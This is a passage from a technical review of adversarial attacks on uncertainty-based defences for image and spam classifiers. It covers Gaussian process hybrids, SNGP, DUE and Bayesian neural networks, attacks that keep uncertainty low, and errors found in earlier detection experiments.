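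Only 0.9% of the MNIST examples built against the plain network also fooled the hybrid, which is close to the hybrid's ordinary error rate. The same attack had transferred well to the plain GP classifiers of Grosse and colleagues on the same kind of data.

As the FGSM step size grew on MNIST, the hybrid's error rose much more slowly than the plain network's. Bradshaw and colleagues also measured the entropy of the class probabilities, which is zero when one class has all the probability and 2.30 when all ten are equal. On FGSM examples built against the plain network, the hybrid's entropy rose towards 2.30 as the perturbations grew, so it became less confident. On CIFAR-10, the hybrid again had lower error and higher entropy than the plain network, but both were very fragile and began to fail at perturbations of around one brightness level per pixel.

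### Why the failed attacks are weak evidence

The researchers ran the l2 attack with its default settings and warn that tuning might make it more effective. Defaults chosen for softmax networks may suit a robustmax especially poorly. In a softmax network, taking logarithms recovers the logit differences exactly, so the attack still has a usable gradient when the network is almost certain. The robustmax keeps every probability at or above β/9, and near that floor the logarithm hardly changes, which leaves the attack little gradient to use.

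Suppose the gap between the two highest latent values has mean 6 and variance 1, and the other classes have negligible probability. The runner-up's q_j is then about one in a billion, far below the floor of 0.00011. Narrowing the gap slightly changes the attacker's objective by only about 0.00005 times the reduction, whereas an objective based on the gap between logits would change by the full reduction. A larger c can compensate in part, but some of the 381 failures may still occur because the objective is nearly flat here. An adaptive attack could instead minimize the gap between the latent means, which has no floor.

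The FGSM results on MNIST have a similar weakness. The hybrid did worse on examples built against the plain network than on examples built with its own gradient. A white-box attacker can use either kind, so testing with only the hybrid's own gradient overstates its robustness. Bradshaw and colleagues suggest that a single step may lower the probability of the correct class without moving towards another class, as happened with plain GP classifiers. On the examples transferred from the plain network, a deeper plain network had about the same error as the hybrid, so adding ordinary layers helped about as much as adding a GP.

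Later results for other defences also suggest caution. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) cites a re-examination of 49 defences with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that needs no tuning. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one defence, and more than 30 percentage points lower for eight of them.

The l2 attack also stops as soon as the label changes. On its successful MNIST examples, the hybrid still typically gave the correct class a probability of about 0.44, so these images lie almost on the decision boundary. They do not test how the hybrid would respond if an attacker continued past the boundary to make it confidently wrong. None of the attacks in the study was designed to keep the entropy or the latent variance low.

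The hybrid did lose confidence on unfamiliar images that were not adversarial. On photographed house numbers, the small MNIST hybrid was right 27.6% of the time and the plain network 30.4%. The average log probability given to the correct digit was −2.15 for the hybrid and −4.69 for the plain network, compared with −2.30 for giving all ten digits equal probability. The plain network was therefore badly overconfident, while the hybrid was not. On another digit collection, however, a hybrid with a deeper network averaged −3.46, so it was also overconfident.

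### Distance between features

The last layer compares images only by the distance between their features. If an altered 3 has exactly the same features as a genuine 8, then every kernel value is the same for both images. Their latent means and variances are therefore also the same, so no threshold on the latent variance can separate them. An attacker only needs to move the image's features into the cluster of 8s, and the image itself can stay far from any real 8.

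The two-point model from earlier shows how little an attacker may have to move the input. With a feature extractor h(x) = 10x in front of the model, training inputs at −0.1 and +0.1 have features −1 and +1. Moving an input from 0.1 to −0.1 changes the class probability from 0.805 to 0.195, and the latent variance is 0.091 at both points. Without the extractor, the attacker would have to move the input ten times as far for the same result.

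Training can make the features even less informative about distance. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes a failure called feature collapse, in which the network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as training data. The paper attributes this to the training objective, which rewards fitting the labels and penalises complexity. Once the fit is good, the network can still reduce the penalty by moving features closer together. The paper also criticises the 25-dimensional feature layer in the 40-layer hybrid of Bradshaw and colleagues, because fewer dimensions increase the risk of collapse.

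*The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2021) reports a related problem in which training pushes the model to correlate all the data points, including those that should be unrelated. This can cause worse overfitting than in an ordinary network. *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2025) disputes part of the explanation and argues that the balance between fit and complexity still matters greatly when choosing the kernel. The dispute concerns how training goes wrong, but an attacker can exploit the features even without any collapse, as the two-point example shows.

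Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tested a detector with the same weakness on ordinary networks. The detector measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes. Borji altered images so heavily that they became hard to recognise, but the network still gave them their original labels. The detector flagged all of these images, but an adaptive attacker then evaded it without becoming less successful. This attack makes large changes that keep the label, unlike attacks that make small changes to flip it, but it defeats the distance measure in the same way.

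### SNGP and DUE

Later hybrid networks try to make distances between features reflect distances between inputs. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, present one called the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). They want the feature extractor to satisfy, for every pair of inputs,

L₁ × (input distance) ≤ (feature distance) ≤ L₂ × (input distance)

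with L₁ above zero. The lower bound rules out feature collapse. The upper bound limits an attacker, who can move the features by at most L₂ times the length of the perturbation.

SNGP relies on residual blocks, layers that add a correction g(x) to their input x. If g multiplies distances by at most α, with α below 1, the block multiplies them by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α. These bounds multiply from block to block, so with ten blocks and α = 0.5, L₁ is about 0.001 and L₂ about 58. Even a network that meets the conditions may therefore distort distances a great deal. SNGP controls α through spectral normalisation, which rescales a layer's weights whenever they could stretch a distance by more than a chosen limit.

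The limits used in practice are too loose for the theory to apply. The SNGP implementation in *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty methods, uses a limit of 6. If each of ten blocks reached that limit, the upper bound would be 7¹⁰, or about 280 million, and the lower bound would disappear. Real networks probably stretch distances far less, but the theory gives no useful guarantee. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), the original SNGP paper, explains that convolutional layers need a larger limit to keep their accuracy, and that the method only roughly controls how much these layers stretch distances.

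Image networks also reduce the number of dimensions, and Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that no network that does this can satisfy both bounds for all inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which a typical extractor reduces to 640 features. At any image, at least 2,432 independent directions therefore leave the features unchanged to a first approximation. Many small steps in such directions can change the pixels a lot while hardly changing the features. The same paper offers a partial explanation for why the constraint still helps: under certain conditions, it preserves distances between the coarse, low-frequency parts of images.

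Deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), by van Amersfoort and colleagues, combines the same constraint with inducing points. SNGP instead approximates the RBF kernel with a fixed number of random wave-shaped functions. Enough training data anywhere can determine all their weights, so SNGP's latent variance may shrink even in regions without data, a problem DUE avoids. DUE also constrains the batch normalisation layers, which rescale features during training and can stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12. DUE's spectral limit is 3, which again exceeds 1.

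Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested how well the uncertainty separates CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers, scoring each model by the chance that a random house number gets a higher uncertainty than a random photograph. A hybrid like that of Bradshaw and colleagues scored 0.876 without the constraint and 0.958 with it. The constrained version also used a different convolutional network, so the constraint may not account for the whole improvement. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) found no direct correlation between enforcing distance awareness and detecting unfamiliar inputs. Even so, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) counts SNGP among the strongest methods that use a single network.

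### Attacks on distance-aware models

Few researchers have attacked these models. *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (2025) applied FGSM to a version of SNGP that forecasts the condition of machinery. The predictions stayed stable at step sizes up to 1.0, and the variance did not rise substantially. The paper attributes this to spectral normalisation and to physical constraints in training. The experiment used a one-step attack on a regression task, so it provides little evidence on whether an iterative attack could change a class label.

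The most direct test of SNGP and DUE comes from an older paper, *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, by Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022). They gave images of letters to models trained on MNIST digits, and images of house numbers to models trained on CIFAR-10. None of the classes is correct for these images, so a good model should reject them. The models rejected any image for which no class reached a probability of 0.9. The white-box attack used ten PGD steps to raise the probability of whichever class was currently the most probable. The budgets were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for letters, and 0.016, 0.031 and 0.063 for house numbers. The table gives the percentage of images that each model rejected. DUQ is a related method that measures distance to one learned centre per class.

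| Images | Model | No attack | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | DUQ | 98 | 78 | 48 | 40 |
| Letters | DUE | 69 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Letters | SNGP | 80 | 17 | 12 | 11 |
| House numbers | DUQ | 100 | 72 | 13 | 4 |
| House numbers | DUE | 95 | 81 | 80 | 82 |
| House numbers | SNGP | 90 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Changes of about four brightness levels per pixel cut the share of house numbers that SNGP rejected from 90% to 2%. Its average entropy fell from 1.04 to 0.04, so it assigned almost all the probability to wrong answers. DUE failed just as badly on letters but remained robust on house numbers.

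That exception may reflect a weak attack. A larger budget includes every perturbation a smaller one allows, so a perfect attack could never do worse with a larger budget. Yet quadrupling the budget left DUE's rejection rate at about 80%, which suggests the attack was getting stuck. DUE computes its probabilities from random samples, and the resulting noise in the gradient could be one cause. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) notes that methods without sampling are easier to attack. In its tests, small perturbations quickly degraded DUQ's uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar images.

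Zeng and colleagues attacked images that the models should have rejected even before the attack. An attacker who wants a stop sign to be classified as a speed limit sign has a harder task, because the features must move from one cluster to another within the same small perturbation budget. No published attack on SNGP or DUE appears to test this while also keeping the latent variance low.

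## Whether uncertainty exposes attacks that ignore it

Adversarial examples may not have a higher latent variance than ordinary inputs, even when they come from attacks like those in this section, which are not designed to keep the variance low. The kernel limits how much a small perturbation can change the variance. Grosse and colleagues had expected adversarial examples to lie further from the training data and so to have a higher variance, which would make these attacks easy to detect.

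### A limit on the change in variance

Take an RBF classifier with prior variance 1, an input x, and a perturbed input x′ at distance d from it. Before training, f(x) and f(x′) each have variance 1 and their covariance is k(x, x′). Their difference therefore has variance

1 + 1 − 2k(x, x′) = 2(1 − exp(−d²/2ℓ²))

Training data can only reduce this variance. This is exact in regression, and it also holds for the Laplace approximation and EP with the probit link. Standard deviations obey a triangle inequality: the standard deviation of f(x′) is at most that of f(x) plus that of the difference, and the same is true with x and x′ swapped. The latent standard deviation, which is the square root of the latent variance, therefore changes by at most

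√(2(1 − exp(−d²/2ℓ²)))

This limit never exceeds d/ℓ and is almost exactly d/ℓ for small d. A perturbation of a tenth of a length-scale changes the latent standard deviation by at most 0.1, half a length-scale by at most 0.48, and a full length-scale by at most 0.89. Beyond about 1.18 length-scales, the limit is greater than 1 and no longer restricts anything, because the latent standard deviation always lies between 0 and 1.

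The same limit follows from how *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) describes the latent variance. Each input has its own kernel function, a bump centred on it, and the latent variance measures how far this bump is from the nearest combination of the training points' bumps. A small change to the input moves its bump only slightly, and because the set of combinations is fixed, the distance to it can't change by more than the bump moves.

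The limit is on the absolute change in the standard deviation, so an attack can be easier to detect where the variance is very small. If the latent standard deviation is 0.5, a perturbation of a tenth of a length-scale can only move the variance from 0.25 to between 0.16 and 0.36. If it is 0.02, the same perturbation could raise the variance from 0.0004 to 0.0144, which a defender with a tight threshold would notice.

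### The latent mean can change much more

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the latent mean changes by at most the same quantity multiplied by the norm of the mean function, ‖m‖ = √(Σᵢⱼ tᵢ tⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)). The norm is large when the mean function has to change steeply, as it does when training points of opposite classes lie close together.

Suppose two training points lie a tenth of a length-scale apart and have opposite labels. The labels are the regression targets, as in the earlier two-point model, but the noise variance is 0.001. The kernel between the points is 0.995, so the weights are ±167 and the norm of the mean function is 16.7. The latent mean is −0.83 at one point and +0.83 at the other, while the latent variance is 0.0009 at both. An attacker who moves an input from the first point to the second raises the probability of class +1 from 0.20 to 0.80 without changing the variance.

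With the noise variance of 0.1 used earlier, the norm drops to 0.95 and the same move raises the probability only from 0.48 to 0.52. The label still flips, but with little confidence. The model's confidence in the wrong label depends on how closely it fits contradictory labels, which the latent variance does not reflect.

Low latent variance rules out a large error only if the true function is smooth enough, as measured by its norm. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) shows that without noise, the latent standard deviation at an input equals the largest error interpolation can make there on any function of norm 1. *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018) extends this result to noisy data. If the true function has norm 16.7, the error can be 16.7 times as large.

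Real attacks differ in how far they move an input. With a length-scale of 3.2, the longest that Han and Rubinstein used on digits, turning one black pixel white can change the latent standard deviation by at most 0.31, while adding 0.1 to every pixel can change it by up to 0.80. Uncertainty may therefore expose a one-step attack on all pixels more easily than an attack that keeps the l2 distance short.

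### Rejecting inputs outside a 95% interval

Grosse and colleagues tested a simple defence on their four tasks. They found the intervals covering 95% of the latent means and 95% of the latent variances of benign test inputs, and rejected any input outside either interval. They presented this as a first step and did not tune it. The table gives the percentage of inputs rejected, whether or not the attack had changed the label.

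| Inputs | 3 versus 8 | 1 versus 9 | Malware | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.4 | 8.9 | 11.0 | 8.1 |
| GPFGS, ε = 0.1 | 0 | 9.0 | 0 | 44.6 |
| GPFGS, ε = 0.2 | 0 | 32.0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPFGS, ε = 0.4 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| GPJM | 0 | 29.8 | 0 | 96.6 |
| JSMA on an ordinary network | 0 | 31.3 | 0 | 100 |
| Carlini and Wagner, l2, on the surrogate | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

Grosse and colleagues call the rule quite successful on spam except against Carlini and Wagner's attacks, but it also missed most FGSM examples built on an ordinary network with ε = 0.1. The GP classifier misclassified 93.0% of these, and the rule rejected only 5.9% of them, a lower rate than for benign emails. The rule rejected all the examples built with ε = 0.2, so an attacker could avoid most rejections by choosing the smaller step.

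On 1 versus 9, the rule often rejected inputs that the classifier had labelled correctly. It rejected 31.3% of the JSMA examples, although the classifier still got 99.6% of them right. GPFGS with ε = 0.2 caused far more errors, and the rule rejected about a third of its examples.

On the 3-versus-8 and malware data, it rejected none of the attacked inputs in the table. Most of the malware attacks had failed, so there were few errors to catch on that data. GPJM was an exception, causing the classifier to mislabel 32.5% of the malware examples and 27.1% of the 3-versus-8 examples.

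One possible reason for these failures is that the latent variance cannot exceed its prior value. Under GPFGS with ε = 0.4, the latent means on malware averaged 2.9 × 10⁻⁴¹ in size, so these inputs must lie many length-scales from any training point, and their latent variance should equal the prior value. If enough benign inputs also reach that value, the interval includes it, and no attack can push the variance above the interval. This seems likely on 3 versus 8, where even benign images have latent means around 10⁻⁸.

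A table in the paper's appendix lists values as small as 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶¹ for the same malware inputs. The paper's text describes these values as latent variances, but an RBF classifier's latent variance can't become this small far from the training data. The table's caption calls them standard deviations of the latent function, so they may describe how the latent mean varies across inputs. If the rejection rule used the same values, the experiment did not test the variance hypothesis.

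Even the successes may have had little to do with variance, since the paper does not separate the effects of the two intervals. JSMA examples built on an ordinary network raised the average size of the latent mean on spam from 3.5 to 12.3, so the rule may have rejected them because the mean was unusually large.

Grosse and colleagues measured only the variance for the Gaussian process latent variable model (GPLVM). When classifying 3 versus 8, the variance was 0.0208 for benign images and 0.0207 or 0.0208 under every attack. On spam, GPJM raised the variance about fortyfold, from 0.0000023 to 0.0001, but Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack lowered it slightly.

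### The kernel's norm and the attack's norm

Only the l2 version of Carlini and Wagner's attacks both fooled the GP classifier often and escaped rejection. The 95% rule rejected none of the examples built on the surrogate. Grosse and colleagues conjecture that a classifier is most vulnerable to attacks that use the dual of its kernel's norm. The l2 norm is its own dual, so an RBF kernel, which uses this norm, would be weakest against l2 attacks. They cite a similar result for linear models, which links the norm used in regularisation to the attack that works best.

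The limit on how much the latent standard deviation can rise gives the conjecture some support. It depends only on the l2 distance moved, regardless of direction, and l2 attacks are designed to keep that distance small.

However, the way the attack stops may explain the missed detections better. Its examples tend to end up near the decision boundary, as they did with hybrid networks. On 1 versus 9, the attack reduced the average size of the latent mean from 3.49 to 0.18. Benign latent means are negative for one class and positive for the other, so an interval covering 95% of them has zero near its middle. The rule therefore accepts these inputs even though the classifier's predictions for them are very uncertain. A rule that rejected means close to zero might have caught many of them.

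The other attacks provide little basis for comparison. The l-infinity version rarely fooled the classifier, so its low rejection rates do not show whether the rule would catch a successful l-infinity attack. The l2 version also failed on 1 versus 9 when the attacker built it on an ordinary network, so a matching norm is not enough to make an attack work.

A kernel based on the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all features, would make a good test. The dual of that norm is the l-infinity norm, so the conjecture would predict weakness against l-infinity attacks, whereas the argument from distance would predict that attacks with a small l1 norm are hardest to detect.

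### Predictive entropy and mutual information

A Bayesian neural network offers several measures of uncertainty, and Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, compared two of them. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the class probabilities after averaging over the network's possible weights. Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions:

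mutual information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

Suppose two sampled networks each give a photograph a 50% chance of showing a cat. The predictive entropy is 0.69, the maximum for two classes, but the mutual information is zero because the networks agree. If one network instead gives 99% and the other 1%, the average and the entropy are unchanged, but the mutual information is 0.64. Entropy is therefore high for any ambiguous image, while mutual information is high only if the sampled networks disagree. In a GP classifier, the latent variance plays a role similar to this disagreement. When it is near zero, so is the mutual information, even if the class probability is close to one half.

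Smith and Gal showed the difference between entropy and mutual information by blending pairs of MNIST digits. When they averaged the pixels of two digits, the result looked unlike any real digit, and both measures rose. They also blended digits in the compressed space of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. These blends were realistic but ambiguous digits, and their entropy rose while their mutual information stayed low. A detector based on entropy would raise false alarms on such images.

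They then attacked a network that tells cats from dogs. To approximate a distribution over its weights, they ran it 20 times per photograph with dropout, which switches off random units on each run. The table gives the probability that each measure ranks a random attacked image as more uncertain than a random unattacked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Some of the unattacked images had random noise added.

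| Attack | Labels changed (%) | Entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | 90.0 | 0.071 | 0.728 |
| Momentum iterative | 91.7 | 0.048 | 0.657 |
| One-step gradient | 56.3 | 0.426 | 0.557 |

Mutual information was the only useful detector in the direction they tested, and only against the iterative attacks. But the entropy scores for these attacks were so far below 0.5 that a detector flagging unusually low entropy would have scored 0.93 and 0.95. The network was more confident about the attacked photographs than about most real ones. Smith and Gal explain that an attack that raises the probability of the wrong class also lowers the entropy. Because mutual information cannot exceed entropy, a sufficiently confident error also has low mutual information.

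Smith and Gal found that a dropout network also confidently classified nonsense images decoded from some regions of the autoencoder's compressed space. Combining several dropout networks corrected this in some of those regions. *Logit Disagreement* (2025) describes mutual information as promising but not optimal for recognising unfamiliar inputs.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, treat low entropy as a sign of attack as well as high. In networks that tell AI-generated images from real ones, they found that successful white-box attacks tended to leave the entropy unusually low, while successful black-box attacks often left it high. They think this is because white-box attackers use the gradient to suppress the true class, while black-box attackers push inputs towards the decision boundary. Their defence sets both a lower and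 an upper limit on the entropy, much like the 95% interval. Since there are only two classes, it reverses the label of any image outside the limits instead of rejecting it. Such limits still depend on the attacker ignoring them, and Arce and colleagues found that small perturbations aimed at a BNN's entropy make it a much less effective filter.

### Gaussian process variance on learned features

The best recent result for GP variance comes from a hybrid network. In *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures*, Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues (2025) also worked on recognising AI-generated images, using a GP with an RBF kernel and 1,000 inducing points on features from ResNet50, a standard image network. The attacks used the gradient of a plain ResNet50 classifier, so they ignored the GP.

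On average across FGSM and PGD at three step sizes, a threshold on the latent variance rejected 80.5% of the errors and kept 84.2% of the correct predictions. A threshold on dropout entropy was less strict, rejecting only 37.8% of the errors but keeping all the correct predictions. The variance threshold rejected between 51% and 67% of the errors under FGSM, and at least 99.7% under PGD. The stronger attack was easier to detect, perhaps because its repeated steps moved the features far past the decision boundary into regions without training data.

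This does not contradict the limit derived above, because d in a hybrid network is the distance between features, and a small change in the pixels can move the features a long way. Zhang and colleagues found that the same perturbation budget moved features further in networks that detect AI-generated images than in one that tells dogs from cats, so the high detection rate may not carry over to other tasks.

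### Detection in batches

A defender who can't detect attacked inputs individually may still detect them as a group. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming images with a set of clean ones. One statistic measures the spread of the images' features as one minus the average RBF similarity between pairs. Attacked images may be more or less spread out than clean ones, so the test checks for both. Another statistic measures how each image's features change when random noise is added to the image.

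With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the spread statistic detected every batch of ten PGD images on CIFAR-10 at a budget of four brightness levels per pixel, while an earlier method that compares average features detected 29%. When ten images in a batch of 50 were adversarial, the spread statistic detected 78% of batches. An attack designed to evade it cut detection of fully adversarial batches of ten to 19%. The test can't identify which images are adversarial, and an ordinary change in the incoming images can also trigger it. Because it works on batches, it suits a service that receives many queries better than a car that sees one altered stop sign.

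### When robust training makes detection harder

Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs, can make the network's remaining errors harder to detect. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared many forms of adversarial training. They measured accuracy under attack and how well the uncertainty ranked errors above correct predictions. Several methods improved accuracy under attack but worsened the ranking, so more of the remaining errors had high enough confidence to pass a rejection threshold.

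Their own method trains the network to output evidence for each class instead of only a probability. More total evidence means less uncertainty, and the division of evidence among the classes gives the prediction. During training, an attacker changes the evidence as much as possible, and the network learns to keep it stable. On CIFAR-10, this gave a better combination of robustness and uncertainty ranking than the earlier methods. Unlike the latent variance of an RBF classifier, this uncertainty measure has to be learned from attacked examples.

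## Attacks that keep the uncertainty low

An attacker who knows that the defender rejects uncertain inputs can search for a perturbation that also keeps the uncertainty low. Early claims for Bayesian detectors did not consider such an attacker. Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, found that Bayesian neural networks were uncertain about adversarial images, much as they were about images with random noise, and concluded that this could help detect attacks. Grosse and colleagues responded in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* with an attack that causes confident errors without raising the uncertainty.

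### The HCLU problem

The attack produces high-confidence-low-uncertainty (HCLU) examples. For an input x, it looks for the perturbation δ with the smallest l2 norm that satisfies two conditions:

probability of the wrong class at x + δ > 0.95

latent variance at x + δ ≤ latent variance at x

Because of the second condition, an HCLU example passes any upper limit on the variance that the original input passes. It may still fail the 95% rule described earlier, which also sets a lower limit on the variance and limits on the latent mean. An attacker could add these limits as further conditions.

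No input in the two-point model reaches a class probability of 0.95, so suppose the target is 0.75. An attacker who starts at 0.5 reaches it at −0.675, where the latent variance is 0.167, down from 0.249. The variance condition does not lengthen this perturbation because the attack ends closer to a training point than it began. An attacker who starts from the training point at 1, where the variance is 0.091, has to go past −0.675 and almost to −1 to get the variance low enough, which lengthens the perturbation from 1.68 to 1.99.

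Grosse and colleagues wanted to test BNNs but ran the search on a GP classifier. Smith and Gal had shown that a BNN's uncertainty can change abruptly between neighbouring inputs, so following its gradient is an unreliable way to find inputs with low uncertainty. A GP classifier with a smooth kernel has a smooth latent mean and variance, which makes the problem easier to solve. The attacker can then try the resulting examples on the BNN.

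They searched with L-BFGS-B, an optimisation method that estimates the objective's curvature from recent gradients and keeps each feature within set limits, such as the valid range of a pixel. It can't directly enforce conditions on the classifier's output, so these have to be included another way, for example as penalties in the objective.

In the demonstration *Gaussian Process Classification with GPy*, the search moved some examples away from the data instead of towards the other class. Limiting the variance to 0.9 times its original value forced the examples closer to the training data, so the variance condition may sometimes help the attacker.

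### Success rate and perturbation size

Grosse and colleagues trained each GP classifier on only 750 samples. They used the spam data, two pairs of MNIST digits and two pairs of classes from Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothing. The attack changed the label of every input, though the probability of the wrong class often ended at about 0.948, just below the target. They also ran the attack without the variance condition. The table gives the average perturbation sizes. A dash means that no separate figure is available.

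| Task | Confidence condition only | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| MNIST, 3 versus 8 | 0.029 | 0.030 |
| MNIST, 1 versus 9 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| Fashion-MNIST, sandals versus sneakers | – | 0.019 |
| Fashion-MNIST, trousers versus ankle boots | – | 0.194 |

The variance condition barely increased the size of the perturbation. The largest relative increase was on spam, where it was still smaller than the spread between emails. The condition lowered the latent variance on every task except trousers versus boots, where the variance stayed within about 1% of its original value with or without it.

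These sizes are l2 measurements per feature, which probably means the root-mean-square change. If so, the full perturbation for 3 versus 8 has a length of about 0.84, slightly less than that of turning one black pixel white. For trousers versus boots it is about 5.4, nearly twice the length of adding 0.1 to every pixel. The published images show the examples with the smallest perturbations, so typical adversarial examples may look less like the originals.

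The small training sets may explain why the variance condition hindered the attacks so little. With 750 training images in 784 dimensions, most test images probably lie far from any training image and so already have a high latent variance. The attacker's situation is then like starting at 0.5 in the two-point model. More training data could lower the variance at ordinary inputs and make the condition harder to meet.

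### Transfer to Bayesian neural networks

Grosse and colleagues then tried the HCLU examples on an ordinary neural network, a BNN and a GP classifier trained on different data. All three lost accuracy on every task. For comparison, they ran Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack on the ordinary network, and the examples from that attack transferred less well.

On the l2 examples, as on benign data, the BNN was usually confident when it was right and uncertain when it was wrong. But it misclassified many of the HCLU examples with high confidence and low uncertainty, and had low confidence in some that it classified correctly.

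However, the two attacks had different confidence targets. The l2 attack required the wrong class to lead by 0.7 in the logits, which gives it a probability of about 0.67 in a two-class network. A probability of 0.95 requires a lead of about 2.9. The contrast may therefore be partly due to the weaker target, not only to building the examples on a Bayesian model.

The BNN's uncertainty was also the variance of its sampled class probabilities rather than a latent variance. Numbers between 0 and 1 with an average of p have a variance of at most p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for p = 0.5 but only 0.0475 for p = 0.95. Any example that makes the BNN very confident therefore also gives it a low variance, even if the attack ignored uncertainty.

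Grosse and colleagues conclude that uncertainty measures cannot serve as a defence. Their results show this for a defence that sets an upper limit on latent variance in small two-class GP classifiers, when the attacker has full access. The results are weaker evidence about large models or attackers without access, especially since the paper gives no detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate. In a later talk, *On the Limitations of Bayesian Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse claimed more cautiously that Bayesian uncertainty is easy to fool once the attacker adapts the optimisation.

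### Attacks on larger Bayesian models

Some evidence from larger models predates HCLU. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten detectors. One of them runs a network repeatedly with dropout and rejects an input if the outputs vary too much. This detector caught 75% of ordinary l2 adversarial examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

Their first adaptive attack treated "detected" as an extra class to avoid. The detector still caught 60% of the examples, because its variance ranges over several orders of magnitude and no single constant could balance it against the length of the perturbation. They then fixed the random dropout choices to get several ordinary networks, and searched for one perturbation that would make them all predict the same wrong class. When the networks' predictions agree, the variance is low, and this attack succeeded 98% of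 the time.

Evading this defence required larger perturbations. The average perturbation grew from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and became about five times as long on CIFAR-10, where it was still imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten defences that they had not completely broken. Differences in the baselines limit the comparison with HCLU, whose increase looks tiny beside these. Carlini and Wagner started from examples that barely crossed the decision boundary, while Grosse and colleagues started from examples that were already highly confident.

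In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) tested how well several kinds of BNN detect attacked images. Their PGD+ attack takes 40 steps to change the predicted label, then 40 more to lower the predictive entropy, within the same perturbation region. They mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain first, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over rejection rates from 0 to 99%. If every attack succeeds, random rejection scores 50%, and a detector that rejects all the clean images first scores 12.5%. They put the score of a perfect detector at 87.5%.

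| Images | How the BNN approximates its weight distribution | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 |
| MNIST | Dropout | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 |
| MNIST | Function-space variational inference | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 77.0 | 22.9 | 19.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Function-space variational inference | 85.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 |

Even plain PGD, which does not target uncertainty, made most of these detectors much worse than random. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* offers an explanation. As an attack crosses the decision boundary, the uncertainty first rises and then falls as the wrong class becomes more probable. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves the uncertainty high, while one that continues makes the model confident again. Latent variance can behave differently, because it rises when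 an attack overshoots into a region without data.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that approaches exact inference as its runs get longer, remained better than random on MNIST, but PGD+ reduced its score to 41.3% on Fashion-MNIST. The MNIST attacks could change every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, a large perturbation. Feng and colleagues leave the effect of weaker attacks on detection to future work.

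Much smaller perturbations can lower the uncertainty of other models. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tested three attacks (PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and AutoAttack) on CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text. Changes of one brightness level per pixel lowered both accuracy and entropy on most of 16 datasets.

### Errors in the earlier detection results

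Feng and colleagues also re-examined the experiment in which Smith and Gal found that mutual information could detect attacks on a network for cats and dogs. They found three errors in the code:

- The batch normalisation layers were still in training mode. Because the code processed clean, noisy and attacked images in separate batches, the statistics of each batch could help tell the groups apart.
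- The code clipped the noisy images to values between 0 and 1, although their pixels ranged up to 255. This destroyed most of the image content and made the noisy images look very similar, so the network had little uncertainty about them. They counted as unattacked images, which made the detector look better.
- The attack applied the softmax function twice. In a two-class network, this turns a probability of 1 into 0.73, which weakens the attack.

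With these errors fixed, detection was no better than random, and mutual information had no advantage over entropy. The scores of 0.728 and 0.657 given earlier for mutual information are therefore not evidence that it detects attacks.

### Corrupting the uncertainty without changing the label

An attacker may want to damage only the uncertainty estimates. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, lower a network's confidence on correct predictions and raise it on incorrect ones. Their attack computes the gradient of the confidence and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that produces the intended change. If this would change the predicted label, the attack halves ε and tries again. Accuracy stays the same, so monitoring accuracy alone does not reveal the attack.

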